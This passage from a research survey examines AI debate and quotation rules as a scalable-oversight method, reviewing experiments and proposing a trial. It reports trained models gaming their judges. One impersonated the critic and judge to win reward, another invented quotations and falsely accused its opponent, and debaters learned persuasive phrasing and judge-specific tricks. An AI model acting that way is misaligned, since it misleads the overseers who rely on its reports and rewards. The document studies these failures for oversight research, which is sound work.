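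The judges' confidence before each session gives some reassurance. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average of

$$(\text{confidence} - \text{outcome})^2,$$

where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reported 50% would get 0.25. Judges started with similar scores, 0.272 before debates and 0.266 before consultancies, so the selected judges don't seem to have known more about COVID-19. They may still have been better at weighing arguments.

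After debates, the score improved to 0.231, slightly better than always saying 50%. After consultancies, in which a person supervises a single unreliable adviser, it worsened to 0.335, so the person would have scored better by always saying 50%.

The evidence on climate claims is harder to assess. According to an appendix in one version of the paper, only model judges evaluated these claims, but the published abstract also includes them in the human results. The set described in the appendix has 146 true claims and 37 false ones. A judge who always answered "true" would be right about 80% of the time on that set, so 70% accuracy would be poor.

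GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 debates more accurately when it was given the background and beliefs of a real participant to imitate. Its accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew that background. GPT-4o also wrote the arguments, so a different judge might respond differently.

### Debating unfamiliar science without supplied sources

Carro and colleagues also studied judges with prior beliefs, but they mention no source texts or citation rules when describing the debates. Their debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, apparently had only what the model had learned in training. Such debaters may still mention a study from memory, but there is no fixed corpus in which to look it up.

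The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. For example, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the participants in each condition started with the false general belief.

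Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and had to stay consistent with one of the general beliefs. Each participant judged only one debate, so nothing they learned from one debate could affect their judgment of another.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate group started ten points behind and finished nine points ahead. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and in groups this small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that people moved toward the correct answer after a debate than that they ended up more accurate than people who had heard a consultant.

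Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned anything general from a debate. Another group read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. They answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Confidence was a better sign of accuracy here than in the COVID-19 consultancies. Among people who had read a debate on the subtopic they were judging, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right overall. Among those who were at least 85% confident, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of the verdicts reached that level of confidence.

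### The gap between the two studies

Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates with sources and 57.6% of the time after debates without a supplied pool of sources. This 12.5-point difference does not isolate the effect of citation, because the studies also differ in almost everything else.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | COVID-19 | Ten unfamiliar developments |
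| Sources | A pool of web sources for each claim | None described |
| Debaters | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Judges | Practised and selected | New to the task |
| Debates per judge | About nine | One |
| Judge could question debaters | Yes | No |
| Accuracy after debate | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy after consultancy | About 60% | 48.8% |

The gap is nearly as large in consultancies, at about 11 points. So whatever made the COVID-19 judges more accurate probably wasn't specific to debate. It could have been the citations, which consultants also had, but it could equally have been years of news about the pandemic or easier questions.

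Citations might even have lowered judges' accuracy on COVID-19 claims. The pools contained misinformation that the researchers had deliberately sought out, and a debater defending the wrong answer could cite it. Judges could still have scored 70% if the claims were easy enough. Only comparing the same debates with and without the pool would show whether citations lowered accuracy.

### A policy-debating system and its three million cards

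American school and university students have debated from published sources for decades. In competitive policy debate, one team proposes a plan and the other argues against it, and both rely on pieces of evidence called cards. A card contains a quotation from a published source, often several pages long, with the important words highlighted. It also has a full citation and a "tag", a short claim that the quotation is meant to support.

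*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which produces all eight speeches of a policy debate. Its corpus contains more than three million cards that students had used in tournaments. Its rules require every substantive claim to be traceable to a particular card.

Several copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, share the work of building an argument. One writes search queries, and the software finds cards that contain the same words. The models read the results and search again, often going through hundreds of cards for one argument. They then choose a card and write the argument in a fixed format. Another copy reviews the argument and sends it back with criticisms until it approves it or the system reaches a set number of attempts.

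This review is the main safeguard against a tag that goes beyond what its card supports. Drawing quotations from an existing collection should make invented sources rare, but it doesn't ensure that the tag is accurate. But the reviewer is the same model as the writer. In Ji's panels of identical models, the copies tended to make the same mistakes, and a reviewer that misreads a card the same way the writer did will approve the tag.

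Roush and colleagues asked five experienced debate coaches to compare three of the system's arguments with three that people had written on the same topic, and repeated the test three times. The coaches scored each argument from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which.

| What the coaches scored | DeepDebater | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately the tag summarises the card | 4.81 | 4.05 |
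| Accuracy of the claims | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Overall quality | 4.32 | 3.65 |

The largest advantage was in faithfulness to the card. This is encouraging because models given real sources most often go wrong when they summarize a long quotation in one line. But the sample is tiny, and the coaches were experts in debating, not necessarily in the subjects of the cards. Their scores are also averages, which can hide one seriously misleading tag among several good ones. Rating whether the card supports each claim would be more informative.

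The researchers also ran 20 simulated debates against human-written cases. A judge based on Google's Gemini gave DeepDebater 17 wins (85%), including nine of the ten debates in which it opposed the plan. With only 20 debates, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Claude judged the same transcripts and gave it 80%. The result for GPT-4.1 is 83%, which would be possible only if some of the 20 debates had no clear winner.

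These wins are weak evidence of accuracy. Policy debates are about whether a plan is a good idea, and the experiment had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with. The human contribution was also a written case, with no mention of a person who could reply to the system's arguments. A better test of honesty would be to give the system a resolution with a known answer and check whether it does as well defending the wrong side as the right one.

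Roush and colleagues acknowledge that their search is limited because it matches keywords, so a query about "heart attacks" can miss a card that says "myocardial infarction". They expect large improvements from a search based on meaning, but processing millions of cards that way would take a lot of computation. For oversight, a missed card matters most when it contains evidence against the system's argument. The system would then appear to be quoting selectively, even though the search never returned the card.

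### Who chooses the corpus

Students made DeepDebater's cards to win debates, so the collection contains arguments on both sides of many questions. A claim's popularity in the collection reflects how useful debaters found it rather than how likely it is to be true. Even if a tag is faithful to its card and the card is faithful to its article, the article can be wrong.

Fact-checkers often restrict the corpus to sources they trust. *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025) presents Climinator, a system in which several language models act as advocates and another as mediator. It draws on sources such as peer-reviewed papers and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

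CLIMINATOR's designers also tried adding an advocate that denied mainstream climate science. *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate* explains that they wanted to make the system more robust to arguments that exploit its blind spots. The advocate questioned, for instance, how far sea levels will rise and how much humans contribute to emissions. The exchanges still reliably ended at the scientific consensus.

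That is the right result when the consensus is right, as it is on whether humans are warming the planet. But the test can't show whether Climinator would detect a mistake in its trusted sources, because Leippold and colleagues used claims from Climate Feedback and Skeptical Science, two websites that check climate claims against the same scientific literature. If an IPCC report contained an error that the websites had repeated, Climinator would be scored as correct for repeating it too.

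Opening the corpus to everyone creates the opposite problem, because the number of sources supporting a claim is no longer strong evidence that it is true. Suppose a judge thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and sources on such questions are right 80% of the time. One source in favour makes the claim 80% likely. Three independent sources raise the odds to $4^3$, or 64 to 1 (more than 98%). But if all three are news articles about the same study, the claim is still only 80% likely. A debater can cite all three with accurate quotations and working links, and the opponent has to find out that they share an origin.

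A one-sided corpus also weakens the most useful evidence in a debate, an opponent's failure to reply. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the judge was 84% sure of an answer when a strong opponent didn't reply, but only 64% sure when a weak opponent didn't. Removing half of the documents needed for rebuttals makes the strong opponent no better than the weak one, but a judge who doesn't know the documents are missing will still be 84% sure when that opponent doesn't reply.

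Some of these problems are fixable. The organizers could let each side add documents before the debate starts, and could publish a list of any documents they exclude, with reasons. Debaters could also be allowed to cite evidence about a source, such as a retraction, its funding or a failed attempt to repeat the study. None of the experiments here tested such rules. The rules would take up some of the debate's limited space, and a dishonest debater could use them to cast doubt on good sources.

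### What no document states

Some true answers aren't stated in any document. For example, an answer may follow from combining two papers that were written independently. The debater can quote both papers, but no passage supports the conclusion on its own, so the judge has to check the reasoning that connects them. A strict rule that every claim needs a supporting passage would forbid the honest debater from stating the conclusion, which is the most important claim.

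Some knowledge is never published. An engineer may know from experience that a part fails in cold weather, and a laboratory may never publish an experiment that didn't work. Debaters can't find this knowledge by searching harder, so the side whose evidence happened to be published has an advantage, even if both debaters are skilled.

Distrusting claims without citations is a particular problem when overseeing systems that know more than people do. Suppose a model has correctly worked out that a standard treatment is harmful, but every guideline still recommends it. The dishonest debater can quote a dozen genuine, relevant documents, while the honest one has none to cite. A judge who has learned to distrust uncited claims will side with the guidelines. To win, the honest debater would need other evidence the judge can check, such as a new, repeatable analysis of patient records.

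## Training debaters to quote

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments have used debaters that were prompted but not trained to debate. Training could change how debaters quote, because a debater rewarded when the judge sides with it will learn to quote whichever passages persuade the judge, including those that only look decisive.

### Rewarding answers that come with a quotation

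Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a model to quote, without an opponent. Their system, GopherCite, sends a question to Google Search, and a language model with 280 billion parameters reads the resulting pages. The model writes an answer, then the title of a page, then a quotation from it. As the model writes the quotation, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage from the page, so the model can't invent or alter a quotation.

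An exact quotation can still fail to support the answer, so the researchers paid raters to compare two answers at a time, each with its quotation. The raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the answer they preferred.

Menick and colleagues trained a smaller "reward model" on 33,242 rated pairs to predict the raters' choices. They used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same question. The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported.

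| Method | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating highly rated answers, first attempt | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first attempt | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reference answers written by people scored 83.5% on the factual questions. Each set had only about 120 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the reward model clearly helped. When GopherCite declined to answer the 30% of questions on which it scored lowest, the share of its remaining factual answers that were plausible and supported rose above 90%.

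Menick and colleagues warned that an answer supported by a quote may still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The requirement to quote encourages such answers because a truthful answer also needs a source, and nobody may have written that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

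The reward model also received only the quotation, not the page it came from, so an answer would score just as well if the next sentence on the page contradicted the quotation. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't rule out cherry-picked evidence, such as a study that other researchers had failed to replicate. They suggested adding an opponent, as in debate, to quote the evidence against the answer.

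### Turning a verdict into a reward

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) describes training debaters in the hidden-passage setting. Versions of Claude 2 argued about QuALITY stories, with one speech for each answer and no chance to reply. The judge, another version of Claude 2, saw quotes marked as verified or unverified, much as in Khan and colleagues' debates.

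The judge gave each answer a numerical score, called a logit and written here as $z$. The debaters defending answers A and B then received

$$r_A = z_A - z_B \quad\text{and}\quad r_B = z_B - z_A.$$

The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the judge's odds. If the judge is 80% confident in A, debater A receives 1.39 and debater B receives −1.39. At 95% confidence, the rewards are 2.94 and −2.94.

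A quotation raises this reward only if it sways the judge. The reward doesn't depend on whether the quotation is genuine or the debater's answer is correct. The same model defended both answers, so it spent half of its training defending wrong ones. A story rarely contains a passage that proves a wrong answer, so the model could improve on that half mainly by finding passages that looked decisive or by arguing more persuasively.

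Training made the debaters more persuasive, and choosing the best of several drafts, as Khan and colleagues later did, helped further. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers, and the 73.1% and 77.7% figures average over the same range of debaters. The rise therefore shows that the judge improved, but doesn't show that the debaters' speeches became more informative. Accuracy did not clearly increase with the debaters' strength, and Radhakrishnan did not compare debate with consultancy.

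The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant, even though the debaters could quote as much as they liked. Radhakrishnan had planned to penalise or restrict long quotations if debaters started copying out whole stories, but they never did.

The debaters learned another trick in early runs. When defending a wrong answer, they began by conceding that the other answer might seem right "at first glance". The judge favored this phrasing, although it added no evidence. The problem went away once Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debaters.

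One debate between copies of the strongest debater shows how difficult it is to reward good quotation. The debaters disagreed about where a man named Dan took a character called Blote. One argued for a time machine factory, using a verified quotation in which Blote arrives and says "this must be the assembly area". The other argued for a prison, quoting a passage in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and their machine goes through a barred door. The second quotation failed verification, but the prison was the correct answer.

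Dan seems to have been tricking Blote, in which case the verified quotation shows only what Blote wrongly believed. The unverified passage may have been genuine apart from a small copying error, but the judge had no way to know that. A judge that followed the instruction to trust only verified quotations could easily have rewarded the wrong side.

### Debaters quote more and consultants quote less

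Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters, so any change in the judge's accuracy came from the debaters' speeches. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to imitate human judges. The debater was a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which they first trained to imitate transcripts of earlier debates.

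It then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories, with two speeches per side. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. A version's reward, $r$, was the judge's average final confidence in the answer it defended. The researchers then trained the model to favour the better version, with a target probability of

$$P(\text{prefer version 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-7(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

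If the first version leaves the judge 70% confident and the second leaves it 50% confident, the target is about 80%.

Whether this reward favours misleading quotations depends on how often opponents expose them. In an invented example, a debater can choose between two passages. The sound passage leaves the judge 70% confident in the debater's answer whatever the opponent does. The misleading passage leaves the judge 90% confident if the opponent doesn't expose it and 20% confident if the opponent does. If the opponent exposes it with probability $q$, the misleading passage gives an average reward of $0.9-0.7q$, which is higher than the sound passage's $0.7$ when $q$ is below about 29%.

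Arnesen and colleagues found that training made debates more informative. On 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version that had only imitated transcripts, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, winning about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

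Training also increased the number of quoted words in the debater's speeches by 96% and reduced it in the consultant's by 70%, although the decrease was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims may look weaker next to an opponent's speech with better evidence.

The researchers didn't report how often the quotations supported the debaters' claims, so debaters who quoted more may not have quoted better. The improvement in accuracy suggests that the extra quotations did more good than harm, but training may have improved the arguments in other ways. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they learned more tricks specific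 to one judge.

The opponent's replies seem to have contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaging over models from different stages of training:

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A separate case for each answer, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
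| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Showing the judge both cases together accounts for seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. The judge was also just as accurate after debates with only one speech per side, in which nobody could reply. But a debater can undermine a misleading passage without replying, by quoting another passage that contradicts it.

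### Citing results that the judge can't look up

In mathematics, a debater can cite a theorem that the judge cannot look up. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition-style maths problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge provides the reward. This risks reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

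In the ordinary version, a model called Alice wrote a solution and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts each time. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

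Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. More usefully, debate kept accuracy near its peak. Without Bob, accuracy fell as training continued, while the judge gave Alice higher and higher rewards. This matters because people who didn't have the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

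When Alice trained without a real opponent, she learned to impersonate Bob or the judge in her solutions. In one, she wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" and added approving comments from an imaginary judge. The real judge accepted her wrong answer. By the time training was 60% complete, she was doing this in nearly all her solutions. She didn't develop this habit in the debates with Bob.

The judge's instructions allowed Alice to use standard definitions and well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. But if she cited an advanced theorem, paper or competition solution without fully proving the result, the judge was supposed to rule her solution incorrect. The instructions also warned that Alice "might attempt to cite non-existent results as facts".

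The judge had no corpus or search tool, so it couldn't check whether a theorem existed. The rule avoids this problem by requiring Alice to prove the result. But a correct solution that relies on a real advanced theorem can also lose, so the rule may teach her to avoid such theorems. The rule's effect is unknown because the judge followed it both with and without Bob.

The rule didn't apply to Bob's citations. Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately before answering and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. Bob learned to make up quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. A string search could have caught any words he falsely attributed to Alice or to the question, because both texts were in the transcript.

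Letting Alice reply to Bob made this weaker judge's verdicts more reliable, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched the level she had reached with the normal judge. But Bob kept bluffing, and Alice's replies became more aggressive, with bold text, capital letters and accusations against him.

### Mark it, penalise it or leave it to the opponent

Designers can discourage miscitation during training in three main ways. They can have software mark suspect quotations for the judge, reduce the debater's reward, or leave the opponent to object.

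| Approach | What the debater loses | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mark it | Whatever trust the judge withdraws | Radhakrishnan used marks throughout training but had no version without them |
| Penalise it | Part or all of the reward | Kenton and colleagues told the judge to reject unproved advanced results but had no version without the rule |
| Leave it to the opponent | Whatever the opponent's objection costs | Arnesen and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues compared training with and without an opponent but didn't measure the effect on miscitation |

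Marking quotations as verified or unverified discourages fabrication only if the marks affect the judge's decisions. Khan and colleagues' model judge initially gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones, so training debaters with that judge would not have discouraged fabrication. Training the judge on correct answers could help, but only if unverified quotations appear more often in arguments for wrong answers than in arguments for right ones.

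A direct penalty would work even if the judge ignored the marks. Suppose the reward is the judge's confidence, and an invented quotation raises it from 50% to 70%. A penalty of 0.3 would outweigh that gain, but an honest debater who miscopied a word would also lose 0.3. A dishonest debater could avoid the penalty by putting the invented quotation outside the tags or by copying a misleading fragment exactly.

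None of these experiments deducted a fixed amount for a false quotation, but Kenton and colleagues did penalise arguments that exceeded a word limit. In early runs without a limit, Bob won nearly every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words solved that problem but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Instructions were less successful. The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because he earned more when Alice lost. Simply telling debaters to quote fairly would probably fail for the same reason.

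Penalising quotations that don't support a claim is harder than penalising length or wording, because someone has to judge what a passage means. GopherCite's reward model penalised them indirectly, since it learned from raters who had considered whether each quotation supported the answer. A similar model could score debaters' citations, but debaters might learn to exploit its mistakes, as Alice did with the judge.

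An opponent can point out that a quoted fragment is misleading even if it would pass a string search, but each objection uses up part of the opponent's word limit. Software that makes altered quotations impossible, like GopherCite's, would leave the opponent more words to argue about what the passages mean.

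## What hidden-passage experiments can establish

Judges who can't read a story are more accurate after a debate about it than judges who see only the question. This comparison doesn't show how much the debate itself helped, because a quotation has two effects. It gives the judge information that the other group never gets, and it limits what the debaters can credibly claim. In the *Atom Mystery* debate, the line in which Teena's mother asks about radioisotopes gave the judge new information about the book and made it harder for the opponent to maintain that the conversation took place on the hike.

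Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges are right 60% of the time without help and 80% of the time after reading a few excerpts picked by a neutral reader. If a debate raises their accuracy to 88%, the excerpts could account for 20 of the 28 points and the arguing for only eight. An experiment that measures accuracy only without help and after a debate can't rule this out.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) consider the naive judge a weak baseline for this reason. Comparing debate with consultancy reduces the problem, because consultants can quote too. But a win for debate then shows little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they often hear only the wrong one.

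They propose measuring how much a protocol rewards honesty instead of how accurate it makes the judge. Their agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}},$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives the correct answer after a model argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything a model says would score 0, even if the judge were usually right because the model usually told the truth.

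This is a better test of a training reward, but it doesn't separate a quotation's different effects from one another. When two copies of a model debate simultaneously, the score depends only on how strongly the judge favours the correct answer, so extra information from the story raises the score as well as accuracy.

### Debates with nothing hidden

Researchers can remove the debaters' information advantage by showing the judge everything the debaters see. Khan and colleagues tried this in earlier work, with GPT-4 as both the debaters and the judge. On nine of ten standard tests, the judge was less accurate after a debate than a single model answering alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. The comparison was demanding because the single model's score was the best of several prompting methods.

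The judge could already answer more than 70% of those questions, so Khan and colleagues also tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, but the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. They also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, but it was no more accurate on exam questions after reading debates between copies of GPT-4 than when it answered immediately.

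Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. They also noted that a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge. Hiding the story from the judge prevents this and makes an effect of debate easier to see, but it also means that the experiment itself creates the judge's need for information.

A larger study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), tested both kinds of task. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three reading tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and a program checked their quotations. Five tasks in areas such as maths, logic and science had no hidden text, and the ninth used images that everyone could see. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone.

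| Judge | Reading tasks with hidden text | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

With four judges, one p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence of a benefit. Debate made no clear difference on the image task either. But it beat consultancy on both kinds of text task, so a study with consultancy as its only baseline would have missed the contrast in the table.

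We would expect this contrast if much of the gain came from information, but it isn't proof, because the tasks differ in more than what the judge can see. In one reading task, the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so the honest debater only had to find the right part to quote. In all three reading tasks, every judge did best when it read the text directly.

Kenton and colleagues also let one model choose which answer to defend. On the reading tasks, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate on average when it argued alone than when it had an opponent. But when it chose the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing the mistake if it had an opponent.

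Wrong verdicts also had different causes when the material was hidden than when it was visible. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-task debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's case. In the hidden-passage debates that people judged wrongly, the most common problem was the honest debater's choice of quotations. Better quotations would help with that problem, but not with a judge's failure to follow the logic.

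Results with newer model judges are still mixed when nothing is hidden. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. Accuracy for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Objections that a judge can check

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when arguments help a judge who can see everything relevant. One model wrote a solution to a logic, programming or maths problem. A critic, another copy of the model, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

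| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in accuracy with a critic, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |
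| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) |

Five of the eight gains are statistically significant, but the gpt-oss gain in maths is misleading. Elasky and colleagues also report a score from 0 to 1 that averages the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. For gpt-oss in maths, this score was 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when the judge saw only the solution. The critic therefore only made up for the harm done by the first model's defence of its own work.

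On code and logic, the critic helped only when it was a better classifier than the judge and the judge kept doing its own checking. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts from consultancies, but in only 31% of those from debates. The stronger Qwen judge did so in 99% and 98%, respectively. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

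One of the programming tasks gives an example of a useful objection. The program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a requested total, but it accepted some totals that were too small. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the task and approved the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three points can't have a total of 3, because the smallest possible total is 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

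In another task, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge confidently dismissed the warning, though it could have confirmed it by reading the code. It wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, but the code contained no such case.

Even judges that check may rely heavily on the critic. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because the problems critics get wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues concede that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. One commenter objected that the critic was free to agree with the solution, so the setup was closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate.

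The tree objection helped because the judge had everything needed to check it. In the hidden-passage setting, a debater first has to find something the judge can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of debate's success with hidden stories comes from retrieving this evidence. Retrieval is valuable when a supervisor has more documents than anyone could read, but success at it is weak evidence that debate would help a supervisor follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

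### From short stories to other questions

Even a clear benefit from quotations in the QuALITY debates might not carry over to other subjects. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on questions that draw on much more knowledge, or on political and ethical questions. Their judges also began with no strong opinion, unlike many judges in the studies that used published sources.

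The rule that the judge can't open the text is also unusual. A supervisor who receives a quotation from a contract or a scientific paper can often read the surrounding page. Reading it would make a misleading cut easier to spot and make the judge less dependent on the opponent. A verified mark might also matter less, since the supervisor could find the passage directly.

A judge who finds a decisive flaw in one of two answers can safely choose the other only if one of them is guaranteed to be right. The choice of wrong answer also affects how hard a debate is to judge. Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answer, while Kenton and colleagues picked one at random, which probably made some of their debates easier.

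Khan and colleagues also kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous. For the human experiments, they avoided showing a judge the same story twice, which left 200 usable questions.

Such a filter makes the official answers reliable, but it also stops dishonest debaters from exploiting ambiguous questions. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about TruthfulQA questions that their strongest judge got wrong. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer. Quotations may be much less useful when the dispute is about what the question means.

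Models trained to be honest may also concede or argue weakly for wrong answers, which inflates the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that rewording a small part of a consultant's instructions made the consultant concede on an extra 3% of questions. They recommend stories partly because a long narrative usually contains something to quote for either side, whereas a persuasive proof of a false mathematical answer is hard to write.

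Weak liars could also make debate look less useful than it is. They improve accuracy in consultancy, where a good liar does the most damage, and so shrink its gap with debate. This may be why debate had no advantage when GPT-4 argued in the study by Michael and colleagues. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that all such experiments assume today's models can imitate dishonest behaviour reasonably well.

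### A trial of the citation requirement

The missing experiment on citation requirements could cross two protocols, debate and consultancy, with three quotation rules, giving six conditions, all with human judges.

| Rule | What the debater or consultant may write | What the researchers tell the judge |
|---|---|---|
| No quotations | Claims and descriptions in its own words | Nobody has checked the claims |
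| Unverified quotations | The same, plus passages presented as quotations | Nobody has checked the passages |
| Verified quotations | The same, plus tagged passages | A program has marked whether each passage is in the story |

The researchers would use the same models, questions, answers and number of rounds throughout. To keep the transcripts equally long, they would use Khan and colleagues' limits of 150 words for each debater's argument and 300 for each consultant's, including quotations. Consultants would defend the right and wrong answers to each question equally often. The researchers would randomly assign each judge to one condition, so that no judge would learn to rely on verified marks and then have to judge without them.

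At equal length, debaters who can't quote have more room to argue. The trial would therefore measure the effect of replacing some argument with quotations, which is the relevant effect when the judge's reading time is limited.

Comparing unverified quotations with no quotations would show whether quoting helps when debaters can invent passages. Comparing verified with unverified quotations would show what the check adds. The check might make judges more discerning or discourage debaters from inventing passages. To separate these effects, the researchers could show another group of judges the debates with verified quotations but hide the verification marks. They could also run the checking program silently on the unverified quotations to count how many were invented.

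An extra group of judges could help separate the effect of the information in the passages from the effect of the debaters' arguments. These judges would read a debate without quotations, followed by the genuine passages from the verified debate, listed in story order. The debaters would write shorter arguments to leave room for the list. If these judges were as accurate as those who read the verified debate, the information in the passages would probably explain the whole gain in accuracy. If they were less accurate, the debaters' use of the passages would seem to matter too.

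The consultancy conditions would show whether quotations are useful only with an opponent. If verified quotations helped in debate but not in consultancy, that would probably be because the opponent exposes misleading ones. If they helped equally in both, a citation requirement would be worth having even where a second debater is too expensive.

### How many verdicts the trial needs

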